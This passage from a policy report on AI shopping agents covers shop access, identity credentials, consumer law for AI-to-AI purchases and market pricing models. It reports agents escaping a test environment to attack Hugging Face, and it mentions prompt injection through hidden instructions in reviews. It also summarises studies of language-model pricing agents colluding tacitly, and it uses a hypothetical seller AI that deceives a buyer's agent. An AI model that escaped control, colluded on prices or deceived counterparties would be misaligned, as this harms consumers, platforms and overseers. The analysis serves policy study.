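Businesses have good reasons for caution. A shop can have trouble telling an advocate that has its user's permission from software that a thief runs with a stolen password. An attacker can also take control of a legitimate advocate through prompt injection. Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether mandatory access would give attackers more ways into a platform, and cites a July 2026 incident in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The test involved advanced models, so the incident shows how much damage agents can do but is weak evidence of how often a shopping agent would cause any.

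Agents also increase traffic. Suppose a person visits three shops before buying headphones and an advocate visits 30. The average shop then handles ten times as many visits for each sale. Fees for heavy use could cover the extra cost, although the agents' operators would probably pass them on to users. Shops also worry about who pays when an agent orders the wrong thing, and the bill does not settle this.

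The last concern is losing the customer relationship. A shop earns money from adverts and impulse purchases, and it learns from what customers look at. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity said Amazon objected to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Perplexity has an interest in this explanation, but the loss would be real. It is a weaker reason to exclude agents than fraud, because part of the loss would be the shop's ability to steer customers, and an advocate is supposed to prevent that steering.

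### What verified identity could solve

A shop could admit agents more safely if it could tell who was responsible for each one. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar propose credentials that would provide this information. An operator would first register with a trusted body. When a user appointed an advocate, the advocate would receive a digitally signed credential stating who operates it, what it may do and when its authority expires. Before accepting an order, the shop would check the signature and confirm that the user had not revoked the credential.

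CyberScoop reports that Warner's bill would require operators to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The June draft is less specific. It directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to identify or develop standards for limited, revocable credentials, for verifying an agent's identity and registration, and for records that auditors can check.

Credentials would make a stolen password less useful, because a thief would also need a valid credential. They would let a shop limit one operator's traffic without blocking all agents, and see whom to contact after a mistake. They would not prevent prompt injection, since an agent under a seller's influence would still have a valid credential. They also would not replace the income a shop loses when customers stop seeing its adverts.

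Identification can also disadvantage the user. A shop that recognizes an agent can block it, which is why Perplexity avoided a user-agent string that would identify its agent. If the law required agents to identify themselves, shops could exclude them more easily unless it also required shops to admit them. A shop could also use the credential to link a customer's visits and personalize prices. To prevent this, the advocate could prove that a registered operator is responsible for it while it compares offers, and reveal the user's name only when it places an order.

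The limits written into a credential need similar care. If a user authorizes an advocate to spend up to $200 on headphones and the credential shows the shop this limit, the shop's AI has it before the negotiation starts. The user's bank could enforce the limit instead, and tell the shop only whether it approves the final price.

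## Consumer law when an AI buys from an AI

Once a business admits an advocate, the advocate can buy the wrong thing. Suppose a user asks an advocate to buy one ticket to a band's concert on Saturday, November 14, for no more than $120. The band also plays on Friday. The ticket seller's AI falsely tells the advocate that Friday tickets are valid on either night, and the advocate buys a non-refundable Friday ticket for $110. The user sees the date the next morning and wants the money back.

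Nobody at the ticket company wrote the false statement, and no person read it for the buyer. Existing law is fairly clear on whether the two programs made a contract, but much less clear on whether the seller deceived anyone and who should bear the loss.

### Whether there is a contract

American law has recognized contracts between machines for decades. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* quotes UETA's definition of an electronic agent, a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages "without review or action by an individual."

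Section 14 of UETA allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. The necessary intention comes from the way people program and use the machines. Section 9 treats what a person's electronic agent does as that person's own act. The drafters' example is a computer that orders goods when its owner's stock runs low.

The drafters saw such software as a tool, and people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use. They assumed programs would stay within preset instructions, but foresaw that later programs might learn and write their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition. A user would have a weak argument that a language model is too unpredictable to count as a tool, because the definition fits a language model well and the user chose to let one spend money.

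The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011), supports the same result in New York and elsewhere. A court may not reject a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, provided that their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound." The act does not explain when actions are attributable to a person, so other law has to. Both statutes are settled law, though legislators wrote them long before language models could make purchases.

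The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. The text and official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) explicitly cover systems with unpredictable output. Article 5 protects the validity of contracts that no person reviewed. Article 7 attributes an automated action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

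Article 7 applies this rule only if the parties have not agreed on another procedure. A marketplace's terms could therefore require users to accept whatever their advocates do. Consumer protection law overrides the model law and may forbid such a term.

European law may treat the advocate more like a human representative. Rida (2025), a trainee lawyer in Paris, argues in the opinion piece *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* that an agent's click binds the user only within the authority the user granted. On this view, buying a Friday ticket exceeded the advocate's authority. The seller could reply that the advocate appeared to have permission, since the seller never saw the user's instructions.

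If the advocate is a tool, the wrong date is the user's own mistake, but if it resembles a representative, the purchase may not bind the user. Rida calls the agent a technical means of expressing a person's will, then applies the rules on representatives to it. A court might accept that description but not apply those rules.

A digital credential could prove the advocate's authority to the seller. Rida describes how the EU's planned identity wallet could carry a statement that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person. If the credential also specified "Saturday only," the seller would struggle to claim that it thought Friday was acceptable.

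### Undoing a mistake

In the United States, the most generous rule for a buyer who makes a mistake is section 10(2) of UETA, sometimes cited as section 10(b). It lets an individual cancel after making an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, the individual must also meet three conditions:

- They promptly tell the seller about the error and that they did not intend to be bound.
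- They take reasonable steps to return what they received, or destroy it if the seller asks.
- They have not used it or benefited from it.

A seller cannot exclude this right in its contract, but it can avoid the problem by showing a confirmation screen that lets the buyer correct the order.

Section 10(2) would help a person who typed the wrong date into the seller's chatbot and immediately received a ticket. It probably would not help the advocate's user, because it covers only errors by individuals and leaves a machine's errors to the act's other rules. The user could argue that the error was their own vague instructions, but they gave those instructions to their own advocate, and the section covers only errors made in dealing with the other party's agent.

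A person who shops alone therefore has better protection against a mistake than one who delegates. The drafters wrote the rule because someone dealing with a machine may be unable to stop an order before the seller ships it. The same is true of someone whose advocate has just placed an order. But the seller can't control the advocate's quality, so extending the rule would make sellers pay for badly designed advocates' mistakes.

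Section 10(1) covers errors by machines as well as people, but only if the two sides have agreed beforehand on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one side follows the procedure, that side can cancel if the other would have caught the error by following it too. Consumer Reports gives the example of a spending limit that a user and a retailer agree on for the user's agent. In the concert example, the procedure could require the seller's system to compare the date on each order with the date in the user's original request. But a seller may refuse to agree to this.

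| Cause of the wrong date | Main American rule | Can the user cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| The user mistypes it, and the seller's chatbot offers no chance to correct it | UETA section 10(2) | Yes, if they meet the three conditions |
| The seller skips an agreed check that would have caught it | UETA section 10(1) | Yes, if the user's side followed the procedure |
| The advocate misreads an accurate calendar | General law of mistake | Usually only if the seller had reason to know, or holding the user to the deal would be grossly unfair |
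| The seller's AI gives the advocate false information | Law of misrepresentation | Probably, if the information was important and relying on it was justified |

The concert case belongs in the last row, so the user has a better claim than if the advocate had misread a calendar. American contract law generally lets a buyer cancel over an important false statement even if the seller did not intend to deceive. The user would still have to show that the advocate was reasonable to believe the seller's AI.

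Another solution is Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law, under which a seller may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If the advocate had asked for Saturday, the seller should have known that the user did not expect a Friday ticket. The user may find it harder to show that they could not reasonably have expected the error, because people know that AI agents make mistakes.

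Article 8 also covers interference by third parties, which could include an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in a product review. But the article is optional for countries that enact the model law, and the parties can agree to exclude it. In this respect it protects buyers less than section 10(2) of UETA does.

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive and the UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 let people cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. If an advocate bought the wrong headphones, its user could return them without having to prove there was a mistake or who made it. This right is settled law, but it doesn't cover most passenger transport or leisure services on a fixed date, such as concerts. A buyer with the wrong train or concert ticket would need another argument.

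### Whether the seller deceived anyone

In the EU and the UK, a statement is generally misleading if it is likely to deceive an average consumer and affect what they buy. American regulators similarly consider how a reasonable consumer would understand it. Both standards are based on how people understand a statement. If a seller's AI wrongly tells a buyer's AI that Friday tickets are valid on Saturday, the claim would mislead most people who read it, but only the buyer's AI has read it.

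One argument for protecting users even when only their AI advocate received the seller's false statement is that the statement led to a purchase with the user's money. If consumer law ignored statements made only to software, a seller could lie to advocates while keeping its website accurate for human visitors. Article 10 of the UNCITRAL model law would at least stop the seller from avoiding responsibility on the grounds that it used an automated system itself.

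Fairness also supports the user. The seller wants to enforce its no-refund rule even though only the advocate read it. If the user is bound by a term because their advocate saw it, the seller's false statement to the advocate in the same conversation should count as a statement to the user too.

There are serious arguments against treating the advocate as the consumer. Courts know roughly how people read an advertisement, but AI agents differ too much for there to be an average one. The marketing claims that Cherep and colleagues tested strongly influenced some models and barely affected others. If the law treated the advocate as the consumer, a seller could break it with an accurate description that some model misunderstood.

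Sellers might also argue that the law should expect more of a buyer with an advocate. If the ticket page's terms correctly stated "valid Friday only", a program that can read every term in a second should perhaps have noticed the contradiction. Rida rejects this argument and wants the standard to remain human. In Rida's view, using an assistant should not oblige consumers to be experts or relieve them of all responsibility, and courts should instead examine how the business and the tool's designers shaped the decision.

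A court could apply a human standard to the concert ticket by asking whether the statement would have misled a person who read it, which it would have. That test fails for prompt injection, because a person would either not see the hidden instruction or ignore it. The average consumer would therefore not be misled, even though the advocate was.

Sellers' attempts to manipulate software may therefore need a separate rule. Researchers working with the European Law Institute, a nonprofit that drafts proposals for European law, have suggested one. Slides in the University of Reading's *Algorithmic Contracts ADM Readiness Consumer Law* (2023) include a proposed right for consumers to use digital assistants and a principle that would protect those assistants from manipulation. The rule would have to distinguish hidden commands from ordinary marketing, because banning a true claim that a product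 is a best-seller would also deprive human shoppers of accurate information.

Machines also make it harder to decide what a seller knew or intended. While drafting the model law, UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule for deciding this from how a party designed its system and the circumstances in which it used it. The group left the matter to judges because national laws differ so much. The seller's state of mind matters less where the law prohibits misleading statements regardless of intent, but it could decide a fraud claim.

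### Disclosures that only a machine reads

The no-refund rule raises a related problem. Consumer law often requires sellers to give customers certain information before a sale, but the customer's AI advocate may be the only one to read it.

The E-SIGN Act lets a seller provide legally required written information electronically once the consumer has agreed in a way that reasonably shows they can open the file. It does not change what the seller must disclose or when. UETA requires that the recipient be able to keep the record. These rules give people access to the information but do not ensure that anyone reads it.

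An advocate may read terms that its user would skip, and Ben-Shahar expects good agents to make mandatory disclosures redundant. That seems too optimistic, because agents still need accurate facts, which are easier to find when companies have to publish them. Rules about font size and prominent placement would matter less. A standard data field for the refund policy would be more useful to an advocate than a red warning box.

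A person who sees the word "non-refundable" in a red box just before paying may stop and check the date. An advocate may not do this unless its developer has told it to, and if it doesn't pass the warning on, the user has no chance to check either. A disclosure to an advocate therefore serves its purpose only if the advocate takes it into account or tells the user.

*Position Paper DFA* (2025), by the Portuguese consumer organization DECO, warns that people who deal with chatbots and virtual assistants are often unaware that they have made a contract. DECO proposes explicit consent methods that suit digital purchases, but asking for consent every time would remove much of the convenience of delegating purchases to an AI.

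Advocates should also save what sellers' systems tell them. Under section 8 of UETA, if a seller prevents the recipient from storing or printing an electronic record, the seller cannot enforce it against the recipient. If the no-refund rule appeared only in a chat window that blocked saving, the user could use this section to challenge it. A saved conversation would also show that the seller's AI made the false statement, which the seller might otherwise deny.

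### Who pays for the ticket

The seller is the most obvious party to pay, since its AI made the false statement. Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on March 9, 2026. The document tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law faces a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

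The regulator expects businesses to test their agents before launch, have experienced staff regularly review conversations, and fix problems quickly. An agent that answers questions must give accurate information about prices, products and customers' rights. One that handles refunds must take into account the law and any longer return period the business has promised.

The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but the consumer laws behind it are. The guidance covers customers who deal with a company's agent, but does not discuss customers who send an agent of their own. It therefore holds the ticket seller responsible for what its AI tells people, but doesn't settle whether a false statement to another AI breaks the same rules.

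Few buyers would sue over a $110 ticket, so action by a regulator matters. A fine would discourage the seller from repeating the false statement, but the buyers would get their money back only if the regulator or a court also ordered compensation.

The advocate's provider might share the blame if the advocate ignored accurate information on the ticket page. UNCITRAL's model law leaves claims against providers to other law. Consumer Reports suggests that responsibility could depend on how the advocate connects to the seller. If it logs in with the user's password, responsibility is unclear. If an organization runs it under a separate identity, that organization would be the user's legal agent and might owe the user a duty of care. But Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that current law would treat a provider this way.

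A user could also claim under the provider's contract, but the terms Greenwood reviewed limit what users can recover. With a $100 cap, a user of a free advocate would get back at most $100 of the $110. European product liability law, which Rida mentions, now covers software, but it mainly deals with injury and damage to property or data, so it probably wouldn't cover the price of an unwanted ticket.

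In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority gives the example of a service whose AI agent asks for a customer's preferences and finds the cheapest matching deals. The authority says the service should disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks results and what links it has with suppliers. An advocate that compares prices does much the same, so its provider should expect to follow this advice too.

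It would be reasonable to charge the loss to whoever could most easily have prevented it. Section 10(1) of UETA already applies this rule to agreed security checks. The seller would pay if its AI made a false statement, the advocate's provider if the advocate misread an accurate calendar, and the user if they gave the wrong date. The concert case is harder if the seller's AI made a false statement and the advocate also ignored the correct terms, because both companies could have prevented the error.

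### Disputing the payment

Asking the card company for a refund is often easier than suing. Payment law protects customers most strongly against transactions they never authorized. Here the user authorized the advocate to buy a ticket, so the card company could treat the purchase as a dispute with the seller rather than as fraud.

In the UK, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company share the seller's liability for false statements and broken contracts on items that cost between £100 and £30,000. Another option is chargeback, in which a bank reverses a payment under the card network's rules. Writing for the British consumer organization Which?, Downes says in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know* that it is unclear whether either protection applies to purchases made on an AI's recommendation or inside an AI platform.

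Whether Section 75 applies could depend on how the money reaches the seller. The section normally requires a direct link between the cardholder, the card company and the seller. That link remains if the ticket company charges the user's card, but the card company could argue that it is broken if the advocate's provider charges the user and then buys the ticket with its own money.

Downes adds that fully autonomous purchases are not readily available in the UK, largely because payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale. If the consent request showed the date, the user could stop the purchase. Relaxing the rule would make advocates more convenient but remove a chance for people to catch errors.

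A coalition of global banks also warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, and that the technology risked getting ahead of consumer protections and industry standards (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Banks deal with fraud every day, but they also bear some of its costs, which gives them a reason to favour strict limits on agents. Their warning does not show how often agents cause such losses.

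### Proposals for new rules

On April 15, 2025, the European Law Institute adopted its model rules for contracts that consumers make through digital assistants (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The rules have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them or parties write them into a contract.

According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, the rules separate the consumer's contract with the company that supplies the assistant from the consumer's contract with the business that the assistant buys from. The ticket dispute involves both contracts, because the user could have a claim against the advocate's provider as well as the ticket seller.

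Article 6 would require the assistant's supplier to ask consumers to confirm a purchase, give them a chance to object, or let them opt out entirely. A confirmation request could have shown the user "Friday, November 13, $110, non-refundable," but a user who approves the wrong date will find it harder to blame the advocate. A chance to object would be quicker than confirmation, but it helps only people who see the message in time.

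Articles 12 and 15 cover conflicts of interest and the supplier's duty to warn consumers about trading partners it knows to be problematic. If an advocate's provider had already received complaints about the ticket seller's false answers, this duty could have led it to warn the user. Article 22 limits when the assistant's actions count as the consumer's own. That limit could protect the user more than UETA does, but sellers would then be less certain that an order will stand.

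The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* also covers the supplier's liability to third parties and scales some obligations to a business's size. A supplier that might have to compensate a seller for an order the consumer can reject would have a strong reason to prevent errors. Small suppliers may struggle to insure against such claims, which is one argument for scaling the obligations to size.

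The institute is now preparing standard contract terms with UNCITRAL, a project that runs until March 2027. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft for deals between companies, which the institute had not yet approved when it was produced in May. Standard terms could take effect sooner than legislation, but a ticket seller that benefits from the current uncertainty has little reason to adopt them.

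The European Commission could address some of these gaps in its planned Digital Fairness Act. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, a February 2026 report from the think tank CERRE, gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the expected date of the Commission's proposal and lists digital contracts, subscriptions and personalisation among the main topics of debate. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on the text before it could become law.

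## Prices and welfare when both sides use agents

The law can settle who pays for one wrong ticket, but ticket prices in general depend on how all buyers and sellers behave once many of them use agents. Economists study this with simple models of whole markets, and one invented market is enough to explain most of their findings.

Suppose a company sells a downloadable game that costs nothing to produce. Buyers' willingness to pay ranges evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 might stand for $100, and each buyer wants one copy. At a price p, a share 1 − p of the buyers will buy. Averaged over everyone in the market, the two sides get:

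Seller's profit = p × (1 − p)

Consumer surplus = (1 − p)² / 2

A company that charges everyone the same price earns most at p = 1/2. The table compares this with three other cases.

| Market | Price | Consumer surplus | Sellers' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, one price | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| One seller, perfect personalized pricing | Each buyer's limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
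| Two identical sellers, and every buyer's agent compares them | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One seller, and every buyer's agent refuses to pay more than 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.09 | 0.495 |

With one price, half the buyers don't get the game, even though supplying them would cost nothing, so the total gain falls short of the possible 0.5. A seller that knows every buyer's limit sells to all of them and keeps all the gains, which is the risk when advocates reveal their users' limits. But if two sellers know the limits and every agent compares offers, the sellers will undercut each other's personalized prices until the price reaches 0. Personalized pricing therefore does the most harm where buyers have no other seller to turn to.

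### What agents make cheaper

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when agents make markets cheaper to use. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets help explain why companies exist. These transaction costs include finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps its promises. People do much of this work, and agents could do it at very little cost.

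Search is the clearest case, because an agent can request and compare many quotes at once. Agents also change bargaining. In standard theory, people want to finish a negotiation because their time is scarce, but an agent mainly uses computing power. It could start negotiating a summer rental 18 months ahead and talk to many owners at the same time. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to hurt companies that profit from customers' mistakes, such as phone companies whose customers choose contracts that don't match their usage.

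The chapter makes predictions but leaves the net effect on welfare open. It notes that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but these differences largely persisted. One possible reason is that people's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so searching still took up valuable time. Agents would remove this obstacle but not two others the chapter mentions: sellers can make their products harder to compare, and products that suit different people don't compete closely on price.

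### How much comparison it takes

Cheaper search does not always lower prices. *A Model of Price Adjustment* (Diamond, 1971) analyzes a market in which buyers visit one seller at a time. Suppose many sellers offer the game at 0.30, and getting another quote costs a buyer 0.02 in time or fees. One seller could raise its price to 0.31 without losing customers, since they would spend 0.02 to save 0.01 by leaving. Every seller has the same incentive, so the price rises to 0.5, where a further increase would no longer be profitable.

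The same argument holds if a quote costs 0.0001, although the price rises in smaller steps. In this model, an advocate that makes search a hundred times cheaper does not benefit its user. The price falls only if some buyers compare sellers whether or not they expect to find a better offer.

In *A Model of Sales*, Varian (1980) studied a market where informed buyers go to the cheapest store and uninformed buyers pick a store at random. No single price can last. If all stores charge the same price, any one of them could win all the informed buyers by charging slightly less. But if the price falls far enough, a store earns more by giving up on informed buyers and charging uninformed buyers a high price. Stores therefore vary their prices unpredictably, and customers see the low prices as sales.

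In the game market, let λ be the share of buyers whose agents compare two sellers. Each seller can always charge 0.5 to its half of the remaining buyers, which earns it (1 − λ)/8, and competition for the buyers with agents prevents it from earning more than that on average. The two sellers' combined profit is then (1 − λ)/4. Working out how often they charge each price gives these results:

| Buyers whose agents compare | Average price offered to buyers without an agent | Average best price for buyers with an agent | Sellers' combined profit | Consumer surplus |
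|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | – | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.200 | 0.257 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.125 | 0.361 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.474 |
| 100% | – | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

People without an agent gain almost as much as people with one, because sellers lower their prices for everyone to attract the buyers who compare. This is a strong argument for advocates, since even a modest share of users with agents would help the rest. The argument depends on sellers not being able to tell the two groups apart. If agents carried credentials that sellers could read, a seller could offer agents a price near 0 and still charge everyone else 0.5.

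Greenwald and Kephart (1999), in *Shopbots and Pricebots*, anticipated that sellers would respond to shopbots, which compare prices for buyers, with pricebots, which adjust prices for sellers. Suppose half the buyers use agents, and each seller's pricebot charges 0.01 less than its rival whenever that is profitable. The price starts near 0.5 and falls step by step to about 0.09. One seller then does better by returning to 0.5 and selling only to people who don't compare prices. The rival raises its price to just under 0.5, and the cycle starts again. An advocate that can wait would buy near the bottom of the cycle, which gives it an advantage over a person who needs the item tonight.

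Evidence from shopbots, the first generation of these tools, is mixed. *The Impact of Shopbot Use on Prices and Price Dispersion*, a study of online bookshops, notes that many models predicted lower prices as shopbots spread, but that researchers disagreed on whether price differences between shops would shrink.

### Agents that refuse high prices

When there is only one seller, agents can't help buyers by comparing offers, but they can help by refusing to buy. If every buyer's agent rejects any price above 0.1, and the seller knows this, the seller's best option is to charge 0.1. It then earns 0.09 instead of 0.25, and consumer surplus rises from 0.125 to 0.405.

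Ichihashi and Smolin (2023), in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations*, worked out the version of this strategy that is best for buyers. In their model, an algorithm that the seller understands decides whether to recommend a product, given its price and its value to the buyer. If the algorithm knows the seller's cost, it should recommend the product only when the price equals that cost. The seller then has to sell at cost, and buyers get all the gains from the sale.

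Such a rule is fragile because even a tiny increase in the seller's cost would end all trade. A limit of 0.1 allows only a little room for error. If the game cost 0.12 to make, the seller would stop selling it. With no limit, the seller would charge 0.56 at that cost, and buyers would have a surplus of about 0.097.

An agent that doesn't know the cost needs a more flexible rule. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the seller knows it. For this case, Ichihashi and Smolin's method leads to a simple condition, where v is the game's value to the user:

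Buy if v ≥ 4p − 1

An ordinary agent would buy whenever the game is worth at least its price to the user. At a price of 0.45, an agent following the special rule buys only if the game is worth at least 0.8 to its user, so it turns down a game worth 0.7. At a price of 0.25, it buys for every user, even one who values the game at 0.1. Sales therefore fall much faster as the price rises, which gives the seller a reason to charge less. Average consumer surplus doubles from 0.042 to 0.083, and the seller's average profit falls from 0.083 to 0.042.

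The rule makes users better off on average by having the agent make some decisions that look like mistakes. A user who checked a single purchase, or an auditor who tested purchases one at a time, could reasonably conclude that the agent was disloyal. Individual users would also like an exception, since someone who values the game at 0.7 would rather buy it at 0.45 than help keep prices down for strangers. A user who refused alone would achieve nothing, because a seller won't change its price for one customer in a million. The strategy therefore needs a provider with many users who can't easily overrule the agent. A provider that sets one limit for millions of people also has considerable market power, which competition authorities might question.

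Leaks also do less harm when an agent is committed. Ichihashi and Smolin show that if the seller learns what buyers will pay, the agent's best algorithm changes, but the average price, total consumer surplus and the seller's profit stay the same. Prices vary more between buyers, but under certain conditions the surplus is shared more equally. Most of these results also hold with several sellers.

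### When the seller commits too

In all of these cases, the seller adjusts to a rule that the buyers' agents will not change. Sellers can also commit to a fixed rule. If a company programs its AI never to accept less than 0.5, and buyers' agents can verify this, the agents' best response is to pay 0.5 whenever the game is worth at least that much to the buyer. Buyers' surplus then returns to 0.125 and the seller's profit to 0.25.

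If the buyer commits to pay no more than 0.1 at the same time as the seller commits to accept no less than 0.5, they don't trade and both get 0. Whoever commits first and can prove it has the advantage. Companies may find this easier because they can publish a fixed price, while an advocate must convince sellers that its user won't step in and pay more.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes negotiation between agents as a two-stage game in which people first choose their agents' objectives and the agents then bargain. Giving an agent extreme demands may help its owner against a flexible opponent, but if everyone does it, the agents can destroy the gains they were supposed to divide.

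### When better choices raise prices

The game market has identical products, so agents compete only on price. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with high-, middle- and low-quality products. A platform displays two of them and earns commission on their sales, but AI can also find the third elsewhere. The paper compares an assistant that gives the customer a shortlist of two products with an agent that chooses one and asks for approval.

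Agents that choose for the user and assistants that draw up shortlists can both raise prices. People who compare products themselves may give too little weight to differences in quality, which keeps the price of the best product down. An agent gives quality its full weight, so the maker of the best product can charge more if the newly available alternative is a poor substitute. With an assistant, the maker of the middle product appears next to a better product on some shortlists and a worse one on others. It can charge only one price, so a discount to attract customers with low budgets would also reduce what it earns from everyone else. It may keep its price high and lose the low-budget customers.

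A shortlist can even harm a customer when it includes the best product at a lower price than before. Suppose a customer used to choose between headphones worth $200 to them, priced at $120, and headphones worth $80 to them, priced at $60. They bought the first pair and gained $80. The assistant now offers the first pair for $116 alongside a pair worth $170 to them, priced at $96. The first pair would gain them $84, but it costs 21% more than the other and is worth only 18% more, so the price difference stands out. They buy the cheaper pair and gain $74, $6 less than before. Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox because the assistant ranked the products correctly.

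An agent that chooses for the customer avoids this mistake, and in the model it also earns the platform at least as much as an assistant does. The platform's preferred AI design may benefit both the platform and consumers, harm both, or benefit one at the other's expense, compared with the platform's best arrangement without AI. Guo and colleagues assume that the AI knows each customer's tastes perfectly, so an advocate that misunderstands its user could do worse.

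### Pricing algorithms that avoid competing

If all customers compare prices, two sellers should drive the price of the game to 0. Both would be better off charging 0.5 and splitting the market, which would earn them 1/8 each. Keeping prices high in this way without an agreement is called tacit collusion.

A seller that undercuts its rival can earn up to 1/4 once, but may then face a price war in which both earn nothing. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned in the next pricing period. Keeping the price high pays if:

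(1/8) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1/4

This holds whenever δ is at least 1/2. Sellers that change their prices every day are patient enough to meet this condition, since their δ is almost 1. The threshold stays the same when more buyers use agents that compare prices, because a larger share of such buyers increases both the profit from undercutting and the loss from a price war.

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing algorithms could learn to collude without being instructed to. The algorithms used Q-learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions work best over time. But such software needs long and costly training, and competitors can exploit it.

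Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models don't need that training. They had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing companies over 300 periods and told them to maximize long-run profit. The agents could not communicate, but each saw both companies' recent prices and could leave notes for itself. Prices quickly settled above the competitive level.

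Small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions affected prices. When the instructions repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, total profits came close to what a monopoly would earn. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Only about 1 in 400 sentences in the agents' plans warned against starting a price war, but these warnings were more common under the instructions that led to higher prices. When the researchers inserted the warnings into other agents' notes, those agents charged substantially more. The main findings also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

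Sellers' AI does not always behave this way. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested AI sellers of identical products in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Most conventional learning algorithms ended up charging close to cost, though some took millions of periods to do so. Language models that set a new price every period and were given their rivals' past prices could keep prices high. Models that were given summaries of their own profits and updated their strategy only occasionally moved toward competitive prices when they competed with each other.

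When Bichler and colleagues paired agents with different set-ups, one agent sometimes set a very high price and the other charged somewhat less, but both prices were well above cost. They conclude that a regulator who inspects only a pricing agent's model and instructions could miss the cause of high prices, because prices also depend on what information the agent receives and how often it acts.

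Sellers' agents can also avoid competition by dividing the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to supply, and they tended to specialize in different ones. If only one seller supplies each product, buyers' agents have no competing offers to compare.

Buyers had no agents in these experiments. Advocates might weaken collusion by negotiating discounts in private, because a seller cannot punish a rival's price cut that it doesn't see. But they might strengthen collusion if their providers published every price they found. The experiments don't directly support either possibility.

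### Hidden fees and lower quality

Competition pushes down only the prices that agents compare. Suppose agents compare only the listed price of the game, and both sellers list it at 0 but add an unavoidable fee of 0.5 after the sale. Every buyer accepts the offer. The sellers collect 0.5 per buyer, which equals the average value of the game, so average consumer surplus is 0. People who value the game at less than 0.5 would have been better off not buying it.

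Agents that compare final totals would restore competition, but sellers can look for forms of fees that the agents misread. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) tests this by showing an AI buyer equal fees in different forms. The study measures sellers' profits and the buyer's surplus as well as correct choices, because sellers may still learn which fees an agent misses even if it usually picks the cheaper offer.

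Quality can suffer in the same way. Suppose a better version of the game costs 0.1 more per copy to make and is worth 0.2 more to every buyer. If agents can recognize the better version, competing sellers offer it for 0.1, and consumer surplus rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If agents can't recognize it, they choose the version listed at 0, and nobody produces the better one. An advocate that compares prices well but judges quality poorly could therefore make some products worse.

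### Too many enquiries

An agent can make an enquiry at almost no cost to its user, even when the enquiry costs somebody else money. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applicants who use AI to send customized letters to many employers. Each applicant gains by applying more widely, but employers then have more applications to read and find it harder to choose the right person.

In the game market, suppose answering an enquiry costs a seller 0.002 and every advocate contacts 30 sellers. Each purchase then costs sellers at least 0.06 in total. They have to charge at least that much to break even, which limits consumer surplus to about 0.44. If each advocate contacted only three sellers, the limit would be about 0.49, and prices would still be competitive.

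One remedy is to charge for enquiries. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, has introduced a way for them to charge AI agents for reading their pages. Shahidi and colleagues support the principle that whoever causes a cost should pay it. But a fee for each visit is a search cost, which could raise prices, as in Diamond's model. If an advocate expects all sellers to charge the same, a second quote isn't worth paying for, and sellers then have no reason to keep prices low.

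A provider could solve this by promising that its advocates will always get at least two quotes. The extra quote would usually be a small waste for any one user, but together the extra quotes could bring the price down from 0.5 to nearly 0 for all users.

### Providers that control access to buyers

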